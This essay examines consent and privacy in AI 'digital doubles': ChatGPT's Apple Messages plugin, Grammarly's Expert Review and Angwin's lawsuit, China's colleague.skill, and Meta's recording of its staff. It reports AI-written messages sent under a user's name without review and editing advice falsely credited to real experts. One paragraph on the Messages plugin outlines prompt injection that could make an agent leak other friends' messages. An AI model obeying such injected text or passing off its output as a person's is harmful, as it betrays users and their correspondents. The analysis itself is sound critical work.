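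Lawyers have particular reason to care because their clients rely on confidentiality. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to discuss with clients which devices and accounts third parties can access, including through AI, and to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. For lawyers' own devices, it recommends that firms govern AI with access to messages rather than treat it as a personal convenience. This advice is sensible, and it works because lawyers and clients can agree on rules beforehand, which friends rarely do.

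### Letters, searches and secretaries

Freedom of the Press Foundation argues that the plugin is mainly a problem of human trust, because a contact could just as easily take screenshots and store them with any cloud provider. Encryption has never stopped recipients from sharing messages. The foundation accepts that AI increases the risk but says that the problem "has always been there".

Walsh answers that sharing a screenshot breaks a friend's trust but doesn't let a third party into the conversation. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a user who pastes a friend's text into ChatGPT gives the same company the same words, and the friend is no more likely to hear about it.

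A better distinction is that someone who takes a screenshot has usually read the message and chosen it, so they can notice that it is sensitive and reconsider. A user who asks ChatGPT to suggest follow-ups from yesterday's messages doesn't choose each message, and may expose a friend's medical news while looking for an unpaid bill. The comparison with letters therefore holds for a request about one known message, but weakens as the request gets broader.

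The second comparison is with searching one's own archive. Messages has long had a search box, and few people would feel wronged if a friend used it to find their address. ChatGPT's search is much the same when it finds something the user already knows is there. But unlike a search box, ChatGPT can also read ten years of messages and describe how a friendship cooled, or list which friends seem short of money. Those conclusions may be wrong, and the friends have no chance to correct them.

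Keeping everything on the device would remove only part of the difference. Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends that people who want this kind of help wait for a similar feature that Apple planned for Siri in autumn 2026, which would handle complex requests through a system that hides their content from Apple. That would resolve most of Walsh's worry about a side door, but it wouldn't satisfy a friend who objects to the profile itself, because the user could still read it.

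Executives have long had assistants who read their mail, and the plugin is comparable when it is used in an office. Someone who writes to a chief executive expects an assistant to see the letter, but someone who texts a friend at midnight does not expect an assistant to see the message. An executive's assistant also usually owes a duty of confidentiality, can recognise that an envelope contains something personal, and often replies under their own name. The comparison would be stronger if the plugin's users told their contacts that they had an assistant, which people who write to executives generally know already.

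### When ChatGPT sends the message

ChatGPT can read what correspondents have already written, and the messages it sends can affect what they believe and do next. By default, it asks the user to approve each message before sending it. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that users can allow a message once or always allow sending to a particular chat. OpenAI advises care before choosing the permanent option.

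A known fault can also make the approval prompt unavailable in certain tasks. The Next Web treats this as a failure of the safeguard, while iClarified suggests that the message may simply fail to send. The difference matters to recipients because only the first outcome would deliver a message that nobody had checked.

Approval protects the user from sending something false or embarrassing. It does less for the recipient, who still can't tell how much of the message came from their friend. That hardly matters for a list of free evenings, as long as the list is correct. It matters more for an apology or a letter of condolence, where part of the value lies in the sender's effort, as with McIlroy-Young and colleagues' thank-you notes. Rewriting a draft until it expresses what the user feels still takes some of that effort, but clicking "allow" after a glance takes almost none.

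The permanent option raises the more serious problem. Users may well choose it for the chats where approving every message is most tedious, which are often with a partner or close friend. Danaher and Nyholm's five-condition test is most likely to require the real person in those same relationships. If a husband asks whether his wife is still angry and ChatGPT sends a warm reply that she has not seen, he will wrongly think he has learned how she feels.

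He is also unlikely to check. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' romance-scam experiment explained away a stranger's mistakes, and a message in a familiar thread gives people even less reason to be suspicious.

A recipient who believes that only the user will read the reply may also reveal more. Suppose a friend texts the user about a hospital appointment, and ChatGPT replies by asking how it went. The friend describes the diagnosis, which they might otherwise have kept for a phone call, and the user sees it only that evening. The friend shared it believing that the user had asked, so the failure to disclose ChatGPT's role also undermines the friend's consent.

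Correspondents can also cause trouble through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to an AI system in text that it will read. Anthropic's plugin guards against one version of this by preventing incoming messages from changing the list of people who may contact the assistant. An agent that can search all of a user's threads and reply without approval would be a tempting target, because an attacker might get it to pass on what other friends had written. Requiring the user to approve each message is a useful defence, provided they read what they approve.

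Labelling the messages that ChatGPT sends without review would prevent much of the deception, with few drawbacks. Someone invited to dinner would probably not mind the label, and the husband would know to wait for his wife. The case for labelling a draft that the user has read and corrected is weaker, since people already take advice on difficult messages without saying so.

Wellyanto and colleagues make the more playful suggestion that a product could occasionally ask a friend to guess whether the user or the AI had written a message. They propose this to detect when a double has drifted from the person it imitates, but it would also let the friend know that the AI had written some of the messages.

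### Notice and refusal inside the messaging app

Wellyanto and colleagues argue that if assistants are given access to shared archives at all, the messaging platform should build in consent controls. It could notify the other person when someone connects a conversation to an assistant, and let that person refuse access to the conversation or withdraw it later. OpenAI can't easily do this alone because many of the people affected have no account with it, while Apple already delivers messages to both sides of an iMessage conversation.

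Some services already limit how much of a shared conversation one person can obtain. When the study's lead author requested his data from the dating platforms Tinder and Hinge, they gave him only the messages he had sent, which protected the people he had matched with.

Apple would find it difficult to block the plugin because it reads messages already stored on the user's Mac, with the owner's permission. Apple previously blocked Beeper Mini, an app that brought iMessage to Android phones, but that app depended on Apple's servers (Moon, 2026, *ChatGPT on Mac can now read and respond to Apple iMessages*). The Next Web thinks Apple could stop the plugin only by changing how macOS grants access to the message database, which would also break legitimate software, presumably including backup tools.

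Apple could still offer assistants an official route that respects refusals, and make the unofficial one harder to use. This would work best for iMessage. With SMS and RCS, the other person may be using a phone and app that Apple doesn't control, so the companies would need a common way to pass on notices and refusals. In group chats, if one refusal blocks the whole thread, a single member can stop everyone else from using an assistant. It would be fairer to hide only that member's messages, even if the summary then makes less sense.

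Notifying correspondents can also do harm. Someone gathering evidence of threats from a former partner might want help searching hundreds of messages, and an automatic alert to that partner could put them in danger. A platform could reduce this risk by notifying correspondents only when an assistant may send messages or keep copies, and not when it only searches on the device. Some correspondents would then not know that an assistant had searched their messages, but this use affects them least.

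None of this works well for old messages. Wellyanto and colleagues call notice "the floor" but leave open whether access should require the other person's agreement or continue until that person objects. They acknowledge that a request for agreement now can't reach people who have disappeared from the user's life. While preparing his archive, the lead author reread confidences from close friends who had since died. Other people will have changed their numbers or will ignore a request from someone they met once years ago.

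Treating silence as refusal would close most of a long archive to ChatGPT, including messages that nobody would mind it reading, but treating it as agreement would count the dead and the unreachable as having agreed to everything. A reasonable compromise would be to require agreement for new conversations and restrict old ones to specific searches on the user's own device. The user could still find an address or a photograph from 2014, but ChatGPT could not use a dead friend's confidences to profile that friend or to learn how to write as the user.

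## Grammarly's Expert Review: advice under the names of people who were not asked

Grammarly's Expert Review put the names of writers and academics on editing advice that a language model had generated, apparently without their consent. Grammarly is a writing assistant with a claimed 40 million daily users. Someone who installs OpenAI's Messages plugin, by contrast, has at least agreed to let ChatGPT write in their name.

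Grammarly launched Expert Review in August 2025, and the company renamed itself Superhuman that October. The feature attracted little criticism for months, though Kieran Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, a guide on Carleton College's website, called it "truly bizarre". When Barker gave it an old philosophy paper on a Platonic dialogue, it suggested illustrating Socrates's argument with a modern example and credited the idea to the long-dead philosopher John Dewey.

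In March 2026, Wired reported that the feature used the names of dead professors, and reporters at The Verge found their own colleagues' names in it, according to Writing, Rhetoric, and AI's *Grammarly’s sloppelganger saga* (2026). The Verge's list included Casey Newton, a technology journalist. On 9 March, Newton's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* described his tests of the feature and reported that Superhuman would let experts opt out by email.

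Two days later, the company disabled Expert Review. Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist, filed a class action the same day. She had learned from Newton's article that Grammarly was using her name too. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) puts the company's announcement before the lawsuit, so the company probably ended the feature because of bad publicity.

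### What a user saw

Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes how the feature worked. When a user asked for a review, Grammarly displayed messages that it was "finding experts to review your piece" and "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", along with a short biography listing her achievements. Her name then appeared beside particular passages with comments such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button inserted sample wording into the text.

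Angwin (2026) writes in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the comments looked like the ones people leave for each other in Word or Google Docs. Experts' names carried an icon resembling a verified account's checkmark. Grammarly stated in a disclaimer that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement, but Newton found it a few hundred words down a support page. Users who never opened that page had to infer from phrases such as "inspired by" that the expert had not been involved.

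Grammarly selected experts to suit the subject of the text. Users could narrow the selection by clicking on topics, but could not choose a particular reviewer. Kirchner reports in *After criticism* that a free account was enough to get a review, but that after a few demonstrations users had to pay to see and insert the suggested wording, which supposedly drew on the named expert's ideas.

Expert Review was a limited digital double. Users could not converse with it, and it had no access to anyone's private messages, but it produced new advice for each text and presented it as what a particular person might suggest. The writer Ingrid Burrington called the results "sloppelgangers", according to Defector's *Vindicated at last in my years long loathing of Grammarly*.

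### How well the advice matched the experts

Newton gave Grammarly a colleague's draft about a protest at OpenAI. It advised opening with sensory details such as "a chant echoing off glass towers", under the name of John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. Newton thought this was bland. He also found that the advice under the name of Kara Swisher, a journalist he knows, was nothing like the blunt suggestions she gives him. Most Grammarly users have never received an edit from Swisher, so they, like the strangers in the Individual Turing Test, would be unlikely to notice the difference.

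The advice under Angwin's name could have done more damage. For a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' information to Facebook, Grammarly suggested replacing the first sentence with a story about Laura, an invented patient with a chronic condition who books an appointment online. A reporter who clicked to accept the suggestion would have put her into a news story, apparently on the recommendation of an award-winning investigative journalist.

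A better language model might have avoided inventing Laura, but it would still have had little information about how Angwin edits. An author's published articles are finished prose, often edited by other people, and give little evidence of what the author would tell someone else to change. When Newton edited the same draft himself, he wondered whether one protest could lead into the wider backlash against AI, and he and his colleague exchanged several versions. Very little of that process would be visible in his published columns.

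Bad advice can harm both the user who follows it and the expert whose name is on it. Angwin alleges in the complaint that a student who got a poor grade after following such advice might think less of her, although she had nothing to do with it.

### Discussing an author, imitating one and selling advice in their name

Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, said the feature used publicly available information to offer suggestions "inspired by the published work of influential voices". He later defended the idea on The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, whose host, Nilay Patel, had also found his name in Expert Review. *Sloppelgängers* recounts that Patel asked three times how much the company should pay to use his name. Mehrotra replied that people should get attribution when others use their work.

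That is a good defence of discussing published work. Below the advice about sensory details, Grammarly said that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with vivid scenes before it turns to dates and context. Readers can check that claim against the book, and a writing teacher could make it without asking Carreyrou. If Grammarly had offered its own advice and cited the book as an example, he would have had little to complain about.

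Imitating a writer's style is more contentious, but there are good reasons to allow it. Parody depends on it, and many writers learn by copying others. Rothman (2026), in *Grammarly Lawsuit Shows Existing Laws Can Combat Deepfakes*, argues that the law should keep allowing it when nobody is confused about who wrote or endorsed the words. Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is a leading expert on the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or identity.

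Newton points out that an ordinary chatbot, if asked, will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" without his permission and without paying him. He thinks Expert Review was worse, but admits that the difference is narrower than he would like. One important difference is who brings up the name. Someone who asks a chatbot to imitate Newton knows they will get an imitation. Grammarly's users asked for feedback on their writing, and the company added the names of people they might admire.

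Selling advice under someone's name is much harder to defend, and calling it attribution doesn't help. Attribution tells readers who wrote or thought of something, and Angwin had not written the advice about Laura or suggested anything like it.

The names also made the product more attractive. Advice such as "Sharpen the opening" is equally useful without Angwin's name beside it, but her name gives the user a reason to trust it and perhaps to pay for more. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly was using scholars' authority to make the feedback "feel more credible and domain-specific".

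Superhuman eventually conceded much of this. Ailian Gan, its director of product management, apologised and said that the company had "clearly missed the mark", in a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission*. Mehrotra also apologised and later called Expert Review a "bad feature", but he said that it had "very little usage" and that the legal claims were "without merit". Low usage would mean that fewer people received bad advice, but it does not affect whether the company should have asked the experts first.

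### Why the opt-out was not consent

Experts could opt out only if they knew that Superhuman was using their names, and the company had not told them. Angwin wrote three days after the feature closed that no public list of the experts existed. Searching the product was not reliable either. Newton signed up for a trial, ran two drafts through Expert Review and clicked on topics, but his own name never came up. He knew he was included only because The Verge had reported it.

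The notes for *Short*, a podcast episode with Angwin and Romer-Friedman, invite people to email the lawyers to find out whether their names are in the list of experts that Grammarly used. Someone who learns through a lawsuit against the company that it used their name has not given the informed consent that the five-condition test requires.

An opt-out treats silence as permission, which only makes sense if people know what they would be permitting. Superhuman could not distinguish people who had never heard of Expert Review from those who had and were happy to take part, because neither group sent an email. Dead people could not opt out at all. The A.V. Club's *Grammarly's AI is recruiting writers, alive and dead* observes that Carl Sagan, unlike the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, could not object to becoming a chatbot.

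An opt-out can be reasonable for search engines, because website owners generally know they are listed, can block a search engine with a short file and usually want visitors. Expert Review met none of these conditions. The experts didn't know about it, and each review could attribute something new to them. An opt-out in March also did nothing about the advice users had received under the experts' names since the previous August.

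The company could have asked people before using their names. Angwin alleges that Expert Review used hundreds of names, and many belonged to working journalists and academics, who are easy to contact. If the software chose names while running, the company might not have known all of them in advance, but it should then have either restricted the software to people who had agreed or left out names altogether.

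If Grammarly had asked the experts first, its product would probably have been smaller and more expensive. Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for Rebind, a company that signs contracts with its commentators and shows readers their exact words alongside the book. He has an obvious interest in presenting this as the better model, but it does avoid invented advice. Mehrotra has also described a future version of Expert Review in which experts choose to participate and control how the product represents their knowledge. Their agreement alone would not make the advice sound like theirs, so they would still need to test it and reject what they disagreed with.

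### Angwin's lawsuit

Angwin filed *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform* (26 Civ. 02005) in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Her *Class Action Complaint* makes four claims.

| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| California common law | Taking someone's identity for one's own advantage without consent, and injuring them by doing so |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Knowingly using a name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products, or to sell them, without consent |
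| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Using a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent |
| Unjust enrichment | Unfairly keeping money made at another person's expense |

Angwin lives in New York, but the case involves California law because Superhuman has its headquarters in San Francisco, where she believes it built the tool. The fourth claim is an alternative, in case the others fail.

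The proposed class is everyone in the United States whose name the company used for Expert Review without their consent, with a subclass for residents of New York state. If a judge certifies the class, its members become part of the case automatically. The German-speaking journalists whom Kirchner identified would be left out unless they live in the United States. New York's law protects only living people, so a claim under it would not help Sagan's family. A California statute protects some people's names for 70 years after they die, but Angwin's complaint does not rely on it.

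New York's requirement of written consent matters most for the company's opt-out, because an expert who read about Expert Review and decided not to email still would not have given written consent. None of these claims requires Angwin to prove that users were confused, so the disclaimer also has limited value against them. A notice on every comment that she had nothing to do with it would have informed users better, but the company would still have been using her name in its product.

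Rothman thinks Angwin probably has a strong case if her allegations are accurate. She thinks Angwin could make it stronger, for example by claiming false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. That claim would depend on whether consumers might think Angwin had approved the product, so the checkmark and the buried disclaimer would be important evidence. Rothman also mentions defamation and false light, which concerns misleading portrayals of a person.

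The company's best argument may be that it only referred to authors whose ideas were relevant, as a textbook does. The complaint quotes several phrases that support this reading, including "Applying ideas from". But a textbook refers to ideas an author has published, and the comments beside the user's text went well beyond that. A court could also ask whether the company "knowingly" used each name, as section 3344 requires, particularly if a model picked the experts automatically. Lack of knowledge would be a weak excuse for the period after the press published many of the names.

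Angwin wants a declaration that the company broke the law, an order against further violations, damages, and the money the company made from the experts' names. The $5 million figure in the complaint is only the minimum for bringing this kind of class action in federal court. Romer-Friedman said the real amount would depend on what the company earned from the tool, according to a BBC report republished by BusinessGhana as *Grammarly pulls AI author impersonation tool*. Angwin alleges that the company made millions of dollars from subscriptions that included Expert Review. The tool's share of that money is likely to be difficult to calculate, because subscribers paid $12 a month for about a dozen tools and many may never have opened this one.

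Law360's page for *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. As of June 2026, its only news story was about the original filing.

### When users make the double

Superhuman was clearly the operator of Expert Review, since it built the feature, decided to attach real names and sold access to it. Responsibility is less clear when a company provides the tools and its users decide whom to copy.

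Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted flirtatious chatbots of Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson and other celebrities who had not given permission. Many insisted they were the real celebrities. Users had made many of the chatbots with Meta's chatbot-building tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Swift. Meta removed about a dozen chatbots shortly before Reuters published its report.

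A user who makes a chatbot of Swift is its operator and should answer for choosing her and for telling it to flirt. But that user may be anonymous and unable to pay damages, and Swift's lawyers may never find them. Meta, as the provider, can find the chatbot, read its instructions, switch it off and decide whether to recommend it to other people. It therefore seems fair to hold Meta responsible for what it controls, especially after a complaint. When Meta's employees make a chatbot as part of their work, Meta is also the operator.

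Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes this harder to enforce in the United States, because it generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether it also protects them when their own language model writes the words on a user's instructions. Superhuman would struggle to rely on this protection for Expert Review, because its users supplied neither Angwin's name nor the advice.

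Grammarly's AI Grader fell between these two cases, because the student chose the person to simulate but Grammarly collected the material and built the simulation. Barker describes how the tool asked students for their instructor's name, searched the web for reviews, syllabuses and assignments, and then simulated the grade and feedback that the instructor would give. The feedback was often unrealistic. Barker warns that an English professor who specialises in Russian literature might appear to want more Tolstoy in an essay on Shakespeare.

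Unlike Stephen King, most of these instructors are not famous, so no journalist is likely to tell them that they are in the product. A student who wants to know what a teacher will look for has a more innocent purpose than someone making a flirtatious imitation of Taylor Swift, and the simulation may do the teacher little harm if it stays private. But Grammarly was selling a service that depended on imitating real people, so it should not avoid responsibility just because the student typed the name.

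### How far the right of publicity reaches text

Copyright offers the experts limited help. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright law concerns whether a company copied someone's creative work, while the right of publicity concerns whether it used their identity commercially. The comment "Sharpen the opening" copies nothing that Angwin wrote. Training a model on her articles may raise copyright questions, but those would arise whether or not Grammarly used her name.

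The right-of-publicity statutes in New York and California both cover names, so a company can violate them by selling text under someone's name, even if it never produces a picture or recording.

A double that leaves out the name is a harder legal case. Suppose Grammarly had offered advice from "a blunt Silicon Valley podcaster who has covered the industry since the 1990s". Many readers would think of Swisher. She might have a claim under California's common law, which protects a person's identity even when it is recognisable without a name. New York's statute lists only a name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice, and a text that sounds like her may not fit any of them. A company could probably avoid much of the risk by making the description vaguer, but it would lose most of the benefit of using her reputation.

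Whether the right of publicity applies also depends on the double's purpose. Someone who makes a double of a former partner and talks to it at home is not advertising or selling anything, so the New York statute probably would not apply. It probably would not apply to a user who makes a free chatbot of a celebrity as a hobby either, though it might apply to the platform that profits from the chatbot. The right therefore offers little protection against the private simulations that worry Young.

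Protection also varies by state. Angwin complains that some states cover only advertising and some protect only celebrities, in a New York Times essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026). She wants a federal right of publicity. Rothman replies that nearly every state already recognises some form of the right and most extend it to ordinary people. Much of this protection comes from court decisions, so it is easy to miss in a search of the statutes. Rothman is more persuasive on whether people have rights, but Angwin has a point about how hard those rights can be to use. A little-known academic may have a good claim but be unable to afford to pursue it, which is one reason for bringing a class action.

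### Digital-replica laws

Lawmakers have responded to AI imitations mainly by regulating "digital replicas", which usually means realistic copies of someone's voice or appearance. The best-known federal proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would prohibit making such replicas without consent. A group of senators introduced it in 2025, and it was still a bill when Rothman wrote about it in April 2026. Angwin and Rothman disagree about the need for new laws, but both think the bill would probably not cover a case like Expert Review. It protects a person's "voice or visual likeness", and Grammarly used only names and text.

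Rothman has more general objections to the bill. In its current form, it would let others authorise and control replicas of a person without adequate safeguards to ensure that the person knowingly agreed to each use. A performer could sign a broad contract and later find a replica saying things they had never approved. The bill also doesn't prohibit deceiving the public, so a company with permission to use a replica could pass it off as the real person. And it might override state laws that protect people better.

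California passed two digital-replica laws in 2024. One restricts contracts that let an employer use a replica in place of a performer's own work, and the other covers replicas of dead celebrities. Both define a replica by its voice or visual likeness, so neither would apply to written editing advice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, also from 2024, protects names, but its provision on tools for making unauthorised imitations covers tools that produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness, and does not mention names.

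As a result, a New York statute more than a century old gives Angwin a clearer claim than most laws written with AI in mind. Congress could protect names by adding them to the NO FAKES Act, but a ban on using a writer's name in any AI-generated text could prevent a chatbot from explaining how Carreyrou begins *Bad Blood*. A narrower rule could require consent when a company sells newly generated words as a named person's advice, and leave people free to discuss what that person has written.

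## AI copies of employees in China: consent at work

When an employee of a gaming and media company in China's Shandong province resigned, the company replaced them with an AI double. Colleagues who opened it saw a greeting that introduced it by the former employee's name, as that person's digital avatar, and invited questions at any time. Hou (2026), in *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, reports that the double could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets, prepare PowerPoint presentations and send calendar invitations. The company built it from the employee's chat logs, work documents and decision-making habits, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker* (2026).

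Unlike the writers in Grammarly's Expert Review, this employee reportedly consented, but the evidence is second-hand. Hou relies on an anonymous source at the company. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), which draws on the newspaper Dahe Daily, adds that the employee apparently found the double "kind of fun". One report describes the employee as a man and the other as a woman. Neither report covers whether the company paid for the double, how long it may use it or whether the former employee can have it switched off. Those terms matter because the five-condition test requires consent to continue for as long as the double is in use, and someone who has left the company can't see what it is doing.

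The greeting largely meets the test's disclosure condition. One colleague called the double "a bit dumb" and said it could follow only simple instructions, so it was too limited to mislead anyone for long. The chat logs are a bigger problem, because the employee could not consent on behalf of the other people in them. City News Service identifies the employee as a human resources specialist, whose chats may well include other people's questions about pay, sick leave or a difficult manager.

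### A colleague in a folder of text files

The Shandong case became news during a craze for colleague.skill, a half-joking project that proposed turning coworkers into AI agents. Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026. Jiang reports in *Colleague Skill* that he built it in under four hours, for cases where a colleague quits and leaves behind "a mountain of unmaintained docs". Its slogan was about turning cold goodbyes into warm skills. City News Service reports that it had preset personalities for "ByteDance style" and "old-school state enterprise", and offered to reproduce a colleague's strategies for avoiding blame.

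Many office workers were already worried about losing their jobs to AI, and the joke spread quickly. The World of Chinese (2026) counted more than 6,600 GitHub stars in the first five days, while City News Service reported more than 10,000 over the same period. By late May there were about 18,500. A star is roughly a bookmark, so these figures measure attention, not how many offices made a double of anyone.

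Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) later described the software in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*. A user supplies a colleague's chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots, and a language model sorts what it finds into two documents. One covers the colleague's work, including procedures, standards and rules of thumb, and the other covers their manner, such as how they phrase things and when they push back. The software combines the two into a "skill", a folder of instructions in a format introduced by Anthropic, which an AI agent reads when someone invokes the skill. An agent using an engineer's skill might check new code for weak authentication and exposed personal data before anything less important. If a user objects that "he would not say that", the software records the situation, the wrong response and the right one, then saves a new version of the skill.

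A skill adds text to a model's input without training or otherwise changing the model, so it belongs with the doubles that operators build by describing a person in the prompt. People who talked about "distilling" a colleague borrowed the word from machine learning, where "distillation" means transferring abilities from a large model to a smaller one. Press reports describe the Shandong double as "trained" on the employee's data, but journalists use that word loosely, so the reports don't establish which method the company used.

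A worker who can see a skill can correct it, like any other description in a prompt. The company can also keep the document about her work and delete the one about her manner. But the double can become more capable even if the skill stays the same, because the company can give the same instructions to a newer model. An employee who agreed to a clumsy assistant in April could have a much more capable one working under her name by December.

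Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill reproduces a person faithfully, and they leave open whether it would catch the same mistakes as the engineer it describes. They call for explicit participation and "non-mandatory use", but their software cannot enforce either, since anyone with a colleague's chat logs can run it without telling the colleague.

### Former partners, bosses and a dead teacher

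Other people soon applied the idea outside the office. Ex-skill imitated former partners from their chat histories, including their one-word replies. Boss.skill judged proposals by a particular manager's standards, and mentor.skill gave graduate students feedback in their supervisor's voice. In these last two, junior people copy senior ones, which reverses the usual direction of power at work. A student who uses a double of her supervisor to rehearse a meeting is doing much the same as the Uber staff who practised on "Dara AI". The supervisor still hasn't consented, but he can't lose his job by refusing.

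Some users made doubles of the dead. Hou interviewed Colin, a Peking University student who had built one of his father from his father's messages and voice recordings. Colin told the double about his mother and his doctorate, and said it had helped him and his mother grieve. His father died suddenly in 2021 and could not have foreseen that his son would want to make a double of him.

Zhang Xuefeng was a well-known adviser on university admissions. In April 2026, shortly after his death, developers publicly released a double of him, a skill that drew on his books and interviews to advise students in his style. The OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that nobody had obtained consent and that his company was investigating. The double therefore fails Danaher and Nyholm's consent condition,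 which they would apply most strongly to the recently dead.

The harm could also reach students. Zhang's books can show how he weighed a degree's job prospects against its prestige, but the job market and admissions scores change every year. A family could follow out-of-date advice because it sounds like a man they trusted, and he can no longer correct it.

### Workers who hand over their skills

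The joke was close to what some workplaces already did. Hou reports that some companies routinely require current employees to "submit skills". Sixth Tone, a news site based in Shanghai, has described a worker asked to build a double of himself before leaving Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. In *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han interviewed an intern at a large technology company who had to hand over AI skill projects when her internship ended. Another intern, hired to write animation scripts, found that her real job was to teach a model to write them with a more human feel, even though she could often have written them faster herself.

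Some of these projects don't copy a person. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had written its shared security rules into skills that do the first check of new code. The skills preserve the team's knowledge but don't attribute it to anybody, which suggests that employers could get much of what they want from a double without copying an individual.

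Some workers responded by sabotaging the material. Within a week of colleague.skill's success, Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. It rewrites a document so that it still looks professional but no longer contains the useful knowledge, and it keeps the original as the worker's private backup. China Daily tried it on editorial advice to open a feature with a character in a specific scene, where dialogue or a decision reveals the theme. The tool replaced this with the advice that an opening "can take different forms", depending on the effect the writer wants.

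A similar tool by the AI researcher Lu Cheng, keep-a-hand.skill, helps workers decide what to hold back. It gives the company the standard procedures but withholds the parts that depend on judgment and creativity.

Deng calls her tool a defensive measure, which is fair when an employer won't accept an open refusal. But the tool works only if the employer doesn't notice, and a worker caught using it could face worse consequences than one who openly refused. It also affects people who never asked for a double, such as the next person in the job, who may need to know why a supplier is unreliable and find only advice to choose suppliers carefully.

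### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told its employees in the United States that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take some screenshots, to train AI models. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, covered more than 200 applications and websites. According to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*, the programme could also capture emails, chat messages and browsing history.

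At first, Meta employees could not opt out of the recording on their work laptops. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's head of technology, told staff that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". In early June, after weeks of protest, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request exemptions, as reported in Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026). The memo announcing the change didn't give the criteria for an exemption.

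More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to end the programme, but it was stopped by a security flaw. The flaw, discovered on 18 June, let people across the company see the recordings, including private conversations. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* reports that a first attempt to fix it failed. Meta then suspended the programme and had not resumed it two months later. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that the company has indicated participation will be optional if the programme resumes.

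Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that Meta said it wanted to build agents that can use a computer, and that its spokesperson gave the example of navigating dropdown menus. A model that learns this from thousands of people does not represent any of them, so the five-condition test barely applies to it. The model won't use a former employee's name with colleagues, and nobody will blame that employee for its mistakes.

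The employees still had two of the same complaints as people copied at work. They had no real choice about providing the material, and the agents might take over their work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Bosworth describing a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in 2026. The privacy risk may have been greater than with a double made from selected documents, because the software recorded whatever appeared on the screen.

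The same recordings could also be used to copy individual employees. A year of one manager's emails and chats, for example, would be good material for a double of that manager. Meta said it would use the data only for its stated purpose, so the employees' protection against being copied depended on the company keeping that promise.

### When refusing may cost a job

An employee who is leaving a job can feel the same kind of pressure that the lecturer on a one-year contract would feel. Suppose a company asks a departing accountant to spend her last two weeks building a double of herself. She needs a reference, and the company has not yet paid her severance. Even without a threat, she can see that being unhelpful might put both at risk.

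A departing employee's consent to an AI double could be more meaningful if the company settled her pay and reference first, then offered a separate contract for the double with a fee, a list of permitted tasks and an end date. She could then refuse and lose only the fee. If the company would never ask on those terms because it expects her to say no, its original request probably relied on pressure. The Shandong employee had already resigned and may have felt quite free to agree, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing the terms.

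Employees who are staying have less freedom to refuse. A worker who refuses may seem uncooperative when the company next cuts jobs. Refusing may not protect him either, because if three colleagues who do the same work agree, the company can use their doubles in place of all four. Each person's consent therefore affects the others, and asking each one separately puts pressure on anyone who would rather refuse.

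This is a reason for workers to negotiate together. RTÉ, in an analysis of the Meta programme, argues that the employer has more power but that workers can push back by coordinating how they use their rights. Meta's employees won the 30-minute pause by protesting in large numbers, although it fell far short of what they had asked for. The exemptions protected them less, because employees had to request them from the company and so identify themselves as objectors. A union or an independent officer could handle such requests without passing on the names.

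### Who owns what a worker knows

Employers have a reasonable case for keeping much of this material. They paid for the reports, code reviews and project notes, and they have long expected people to hand over their work when they leave. A new employee who can ask why the team rejected a supplier in 2024 may avoid repeating an expensive mistake. The company also has to cope when the only person who understands a system resigns.

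A worker can argue that a double copies more than the work she did for the company. It also copies her way of calming an angry client, her sense that a set of figures looks wrong and the phrases colleagues recognise as hers, all of which she developed partly before she joined and will take to her next job. Yu Zehui, a lawyer at Beijing Xstar, told Luo and colleagues that a contract clause giving the company her "work products" doesn't automatically let it use her personal information or personality traits indefinitely to train AI. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, similarly distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities a person builds over years.

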